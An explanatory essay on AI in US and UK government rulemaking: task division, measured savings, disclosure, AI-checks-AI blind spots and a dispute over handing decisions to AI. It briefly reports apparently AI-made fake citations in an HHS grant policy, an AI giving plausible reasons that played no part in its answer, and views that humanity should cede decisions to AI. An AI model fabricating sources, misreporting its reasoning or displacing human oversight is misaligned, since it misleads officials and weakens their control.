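People can influence which tasks AI learns first. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, published by the research group Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call for many more people to speed up useful applications such as forecasting systems. One organisation can often do this alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may need wide agreement. They also advise people to plan for "abundant cognition", meaning very cheap thinking by machines, and warn that this may make some current work obsolete.

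### One job, task by task

Writing a federal regulation in the United States is a good test of what AI could do, because it combines routine reading with choices about safety and money. An agency publishes a proposed rule with a long explanation called a preamble, and takes public comments. It must respond to the significant comments before it issues the final rule.

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, suggests in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) treating AI like a diligent junior employee whose work always needs review. Ascher would not use AI where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can easily check whether AI has understood one court case, but would have to redo the research to check a claim that a rule fits every relevant precedent.

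Applied to the whole job, this test gives roughly the following division.

| Task | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding earlier rules and studies | AI, with spot checks | Mistakes are cheap to fix at this stage |
| Grouping identical comments | AI, with spot checks | A sample shows whether it works |
| Suggesting objections to the proposal | AI | Officials can ignore the weak ones |
| Drafting the preamble | AI, then an official | Every fact and citation needs checking |
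| Comparing the rule with one court case | AI, then a lawyer | The lawyer can read the case |
| Summarising thousands of different comments | AI, then an official, if tests go well | A court can strike down the rule over one missed argument |
| Confirming that the rule fits all precedents | A lawyer | Checking takes as long as doing it |
| Meeting the people affected | An official | They often want to speak to a person |
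| Choosing how much safety to require, and at what cost | The agency's leaders | This is a policy decision |
| Signing the rule | The agency's leaders | The law gives them the power and the blame |

Summarising comments is the hardest task to classify as one AI could or could not do itself. Ascher suggests testing AI on old rulemakings, where staff have already read everything, and comparing its results with theirs. If an agency cannot find a good test, he thinks it may have to keep having staff read the comments.

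Agencies may have reason to keep meeting with the public. Dan Berkovitz, a former financial regulator, found that many people affected by the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis wanted to talk to someone in the government, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government*.

A rough calculation shows what this division means for staffing. Suppose a rule takes 2,000 hours of staff time:

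- 400 hours go on tasks that AI can do with spot checks, which take 40 hours.
- 1,000 hours go on tasks that AI can do if staff review the results, which takes 300 hours.
- 600 hours go on tasks that people keep.

The rule now takes 940 hours, only 53% fewer than before, even though AI did most of the work on 70% of the job. If the agency then writes twice as many rules because each one takes less time, it needs almost as many staff as before.

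Benefit casework divides in a similar way. AI can collect records and calculate a payment, and a caseworker can check the unusual results. Deciding whether someone has looked hard enough for work takes more judgement, and a wrong answer can leave a family without money. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if a law specifically permits it and the decision involves no discretion.

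### What governments have measured

The best-known figures for AI in American rulemaking are promises. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, cites a person who attended a demonstration at the Department of Transportation in December 2025 and heard the presenter say Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, later said Gemini should produce a draft in no more than 20 minutes. He wanted a rule to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

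These figures look very optimistic. At the demonstration, Gemini produced something that resembled a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the actual regulatory text was missing. Zerzan told colleagues that they didn't need a perfect rule, or even a very good one, just one that was "good enough," although the department's rules help prevent plane crashes and gas pipeline explosions.

Other agencies have started by using AI to process public comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal. A regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency is testing AI that summarises comments and drafts replies, according to the National Law Review. The agency says the AI is not the "principal basis" for its decisions.

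Better measurements come from Britain, where 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot in a three-month trial and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's 2025 report. If all 72 people in the AI Office's enforcement units saved that much, the Office would gain the equivalent of about four more staff. That is useful, but far short of the 79 extra people it might need in a busy year.

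The Department for Business and Trade ran its own Copilot trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. When evaluators watched people do set tasks, Copilot users analysed data in Excel more slowly and less well than colleagues without it. Both trials took place in late 2024, so newer systems would probably do better.

AI has saved much more time on narrow tasks. In 2025 the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting took about two hours and cost £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, which is less than two seconds per response. They cannot have read everything, so the result depends on how well they chose what to check.

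### Faster work and better decisions

An American court case shows what can happen when checking fails. In 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy and cited research in support. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, federal judge Christopher Cooper found that, of seven cited articles, two seemed to be made up and three were not in the journals named. He called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", though this does not prove that the department used AI.

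On 19 August, Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) largely stopped the department from applying the policy while the case continues. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) reports that the department had cut tens of millions of dollars in grants by then. If looking up a citation takes ten minutes, one person could have checked all seven in just over an hour.

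Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that AI can make an agency more productive without changing what its officials want. An agency that has already made a decision can use AI to write a more convincing justification for it, and more care with citations would not prevent this.

The economist James Broughel also worries about public comments on proposed rules. When the federal spending auditor surveyed 52 offices that write rules, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, which suggested that its sender had something at stake. With AI, expert-sounding comments take almost no work. If agencies start to ignore comments, people with real knowledge will have less reason to write them. Even before chatbots, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about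 internet regulation were fabricated.

AI can help an agency read public comments faster, but it can also make those comments less useful. *Notice & Comment*, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, adds that AI lets an agency summarise and answer comments without anyone really engaging with them. It also notes that critics of the process would reply that officials often become attached to a proposal long before the public sees it.

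In a discussion summarised by the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025), law professor Cary Coglianese argued that AI should be compared with government decision-making as it is now, which is often slow and sometimes biased. He had received a letter from a prisoner who would accept an AI ruling just to get a timely decision. This is a strong argument for automating simple cases with long queues, but a weaker one for automating new safety rules, because a bad rule affects everyone and may take years to reverse.

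### Nobody outside can tell which rules AI wrote

Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks existing law may fail to control AI in rulemaking. To challenge a rule over improper AI use, a person has to know that the agency used AI. But agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings, and readers often cannot detect it, according to the abstract of her paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Courts also usually presume that officials have done their jobs properly. Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with a rule but says "policy decisions are human terrain".

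Federal agencies publish lists of how they use AI. These lists can show that an agency has a tool for sorting public comments, but not which rules the tool affected. The Department of Transportation has already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it. Student Defense, an advocacy group, has sued for records showing whether the Department of Education uses AI to analyse comments.

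Ascher suggests an easier approach, in which members of the public ask for disclosure in their comments on a proposed rule. The agency would then probably have to give a reasoned answer. Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group, opposes any use of AI in federal rulemaking, but because agencies already use it, also recommends ways to limit the harm.

Disclosure would take little staff time. An agency could keep the prompts and drafts with the other records for each rule and name the official who checked them. Ascher wants reviewers to see the prompts because a leading question can push AI towards the answer the user wants.

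### Where AI cannot replace the people who check it

Using one AI system to check another could reduce the need for human reviewers, but as Catalini and colleagues warned, both may have the same blind spots. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the checker from another supplier therefore only partly solves the problem.

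A second AI can catch far fewer errors than expected if it shares a blind spot with the first. Suppose a benefits agency's AI makes 50,000 wrong decisions a year, and the agency expects a second AI to catch 90% of them, leaving 5,000. If 40% of the errors come from a shared blind spot, the second AI misses all 20,000 of those and a tenth of the other 30,000. That leaves 23,000 wrong decisions, more than four times as many as the agency expected. People also make mistakes and often defer to AI, but an experienced caseworker may notice different errors.

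An AI regulator has the additional problem that its best tools may come from the companies it regulates. The AI Office would be in an awkward position if it used Claude to assess Anthropic's safety report. Berkovitz expects opponents of a rule to ask, "Was that an industry-funded AI or what?" (Government Executive, 2025). A supplier can also raise its prices or withdraw a model. The 18-day shutdown of two American models in June 2026 would have halted work at any office that relied only on them. A regulator can reduce this risk by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it then needs engineers to maintain the model.

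Some people have a legal right to human involvement in decisions about them, for example under EU data protection law. Britain relaxed its version in 2025, so organisations there can automate more of these decisions if they tell the people affected and let them ask for human review. This seems a sensible compromise for simple cases, provided reviewers have time to read the file and the power to change the result.

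Someone also has to answer for each decision. A minister can dismiss an official who approves a dangerous rule, and a parliamentary committee can question that official in public, but neither can hold a language model accountable in this way. If one official signs 500 AI-drafted decisions a day, though, the signature means very little. Ascher therefore thinks an agency should use AI only for as much work as its staff have time to review. But the Department of Transportation has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees on net, including more than 100 lawyers, since President Trump returned to office.

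### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies publicly debated a much larger transfer of power to AI. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

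Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei, Altman and Wang all say people should stay in charge, so they disagree most clearly with the unnamed employees. All three run or work for competing companies, and each has a commercial reason to sound more trustworthy than the others.

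Amodei's distinction is helpful but leaves out the cases that matter most to a regulator. Clearly, sorting comments is a task and deciding how many deaths a safety rule should prevent is government. Setting the test score above which an AI model needs extra safeguards falls in between, because it is a technical choice that also determines how much risk the public bears.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) compares AI with an expert agency, which knows more than the legislature that created it and may not share its aims. Legislatures manage this by giving agencies a clear goal, limiting their powers, and requiring them to give reasons and listen to the public. In the same way, AI could research and propose a risk threshold under clear instructions, while an accountable person might still make the final decision. Caputo would leave some matters, such as the military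 use of autonomous AI, to people or to AI under close human supervision.

The comparison is good, but courts and legislatures have had decades to learn how agencies go wrong. An AI system can also give a plausible reason that played no part in its answer. Caputo hopes that researchers will learn to inspect an AI's reasoning more closely than anyone can inspect an official's. If they do, governments could safely delegate more than they can now.

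### When training pays off

The people who do this work will need training, but AI may improve faster than they can learn. In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios:

1. AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do almost any computer-based job follows in about 2028 to 2030.
2. Bottlenecks, such as slower growth in computing power, delay automated AI research until the early 2030s.
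3. Current methods stop improving fairly soon, and a plateau follows that could last several decades.

In the first scenario, AI research could speed up so much that five years of progress would take one year. Todd does not know which scenario is most likely. He has met forecasters with good track records who put the chance of automated AI research during 2026 at 10%. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

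Some people argue for acting as if the first scenario were certain, because the world would be least prepared and each person's help would matter most. Todd replies that a student who has just started college could do very little by 2029. People become more able to help as they gain experience, while the value of early action falls as more people join in. He therefore advises planning for a somewhat later date, though established professionals have less to gain from waiting.

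In a simple example, one year of work by an untrained person has a value of 1 today, and the value of the same work falls by 20% each year. The person can start work now, train for two years to become three times as useful, or train for ten years to become ten times as useful. The table shows the total value of their work if people are needed for three, seven or 25 years, periods that roughly match the three scenarios.

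| Choice | 3 years | 7 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Train for two years | 1.9 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Gain ten years' experience | 0 | 0 | 5.2 |

Two years' training is worthwhile if the work lasts at least four years. For someone considering only the first two scenarios, starting at once is better only if they are more than 80% sure of the shorter one. Ten years' experience does poorly in the table, but the table understates its value because it leaves out the useful work people do while gaining experience. If the experience made someone 100 times as useful, which is the top of Todd's range, the last figure in the table would be 52.

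A person has the most impact in the year when their ability multiplied by their leverage is highest, which Todd describes loosely as the point where rising ability crosses falling leverage. If leverage falls by 20% a year, another year of preparation is worthwhile only if it makes the person at least 25% more able.

The choice of skill matters as much as the length of training. A person who spends two years learning to summarise comments may find that AI already does it well enough. Negotiating with companies, judging evidence and answering for a decision will probably stay with people for longer. An agency can also limit its risk by hiring people on contracts of several years, which it can let end if AI takes over most of their work. If it waits for AI instead and the AI is not good enough, it will have to start training people when it already needs them.
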